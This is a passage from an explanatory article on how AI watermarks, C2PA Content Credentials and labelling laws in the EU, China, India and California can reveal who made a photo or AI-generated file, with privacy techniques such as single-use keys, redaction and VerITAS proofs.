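A company in Europe probably couldn't replace an ordinary watermark with the Stanford method, because the EU requires AI output to be detectable as artificial and the method is designed to prevent anyone from reaching a firm conclusion about one text. Using both wouldn't improve privacy, since the ordinary watermark would still show that each text is AI-made. The method suits countries without such a requirement, or content that the requirement doesn't cover.

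### What a signed file reveals

Content Credentials can include written information, so they can hold much more than a one-bit watermark. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, cameras such as the Leica M11-P and Nikon Z9 can record an image's history from capture through its edits in Adobe's apps, including attribution. Adobe says the credentials may also identify a piece of content's creator. This helps photographers who want credit, but a protester who films the police may not want a name or place in the file.

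Removing the author's name from a file's credentials may not be enough to hide who made it. Every signature comes with a certificate that identifies the signer, usually a company or device rather than a person. But if a camera signs every photo with the same key, the certificates match. Suppose a photographer posts signed holiday pictures under their own name and a signed photo of a protest anonymously. Anyone could compare the certificates and see that one camera took both.

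Google said in September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones would use a new key and certificate for each photo, so that nobody could link two photos through their signatures. It also said the service issuing the certificates would keep no logs, such as IP addresses, that could connect a certificate to a user. The signature still shows that a Google camera app took the photo. Single-use keys also make it harder to identify a camera used to produce fake pictures, since the signatures don't connect those pictures to each other.

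The C2PA standard also allows recorded details to be redacted. The signature covers a list of hashes, one for each detail, rather than the details themselves. An editor can therefore delete the location but leave its hash in place, and the signature on everything else remains valid. The new version of the file must record the removal. The hash of a short detail can still reveal it, because somebody could hash every name on a staff list and look for a match. To prevent this, the standard lets software mix in random data before hashing.

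Redaction protects only the copies made afterwards. If the photographer has already emailed the original, its recipient has the location. The standard also forbids deleting the list of edits, so a reader can still learn which software somebody used and what they did with it.

A camera signs the exact original photo, so cropping out a bystander means the picture can't be checked against the camera's signature unless the photographer publishes the original or readers trust the editing software. In 2024, Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh designed VerITAS, which lets the photographer produce a zero-knowledge proof that the published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits, such as cropping or blurring. Readers can check the proof without seeing the original, so the bystander stays hidden.

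Producing a VerITAS proof for a 90-megabyte photo took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in cloud computing, and checking it took less than a second. A newspaper could afford such proofs for its front page but perhaps not for every picture on its website. Readers need the signer's public key to check the proof, so VerITAS hides what the photographer removed but not which key signed the picture. A photographer who wanted to stay anonymous would also need single-use keys.

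### Identifier rules in China and India

China's rules come closest to requiring a mark that leads to a named person. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The label must include a statement that the content is AI-generated, the service's name or code, and a number for the content. Platforms that distribute the file must add their own name or code and their own content number.

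A service can keep a record of which user received each content number, even though the number itself doesn't identify an account. China's 2023 rules on AI-generated media require services to verify users' real identities, for example by phone or identity card number. An official who found a suspicious video could therefore read the number in its metadata and ask the service who made it. The 2025 measures let services provide content without a visible label when a user asks for it, but they must keep logs of who received it for at least six months, so these users may leave more records than they otherwise might.

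India's amended *Information Technology Rules*, which took effect on February 20, 2026, cover AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video, but not text. Services that let people create such content must, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that includes a unique identifier for the "computer resource", or tool, used to make it. Services may not let users remove the identifier. The rules exempt routine editing and translation that don't change the meaning, so they wouldn't cover much of what upset Claude's users.

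India's rules also require services to warn users that if they break the law with AI-made content, the service may identify them and, where the law allows, give their identity to the victim. This could help a woman find out who made a fake nude image of her. But a politician might claim to be the victim of a satirical video to find out who made it, so the effect of this power depends on how strictly services and courts judge such claims.

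| Rules | Content covered | What the hidden mark must contain | How it could lead to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Text, images, audio, video | A sign that the content is AI-made | Only if the company adds more than the rules require |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | The company, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier | If the company stores the identifier with the account |
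| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | A sign that the content is AI-made, the service's name or code, a content number | Through the service's records of users whose identity it has verified |
| India's amended IT rules | Images, audio, video | A unique identifier for the tool, where feasible | Through the service's account records, if it links them to the content |

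California and China require similar identifiers, but a Chinese service must know who its users are, while California limits what a company may keep about people who use its checking tool. That limit doesn't cover people who generate content, so a Californian company could store every identifier beside the account that produced it without breaking the Act's rules on checking tools. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring random identifiers and forbidding companies to keep the link between an identifier and an account for longer than they need it to investigate abuse.
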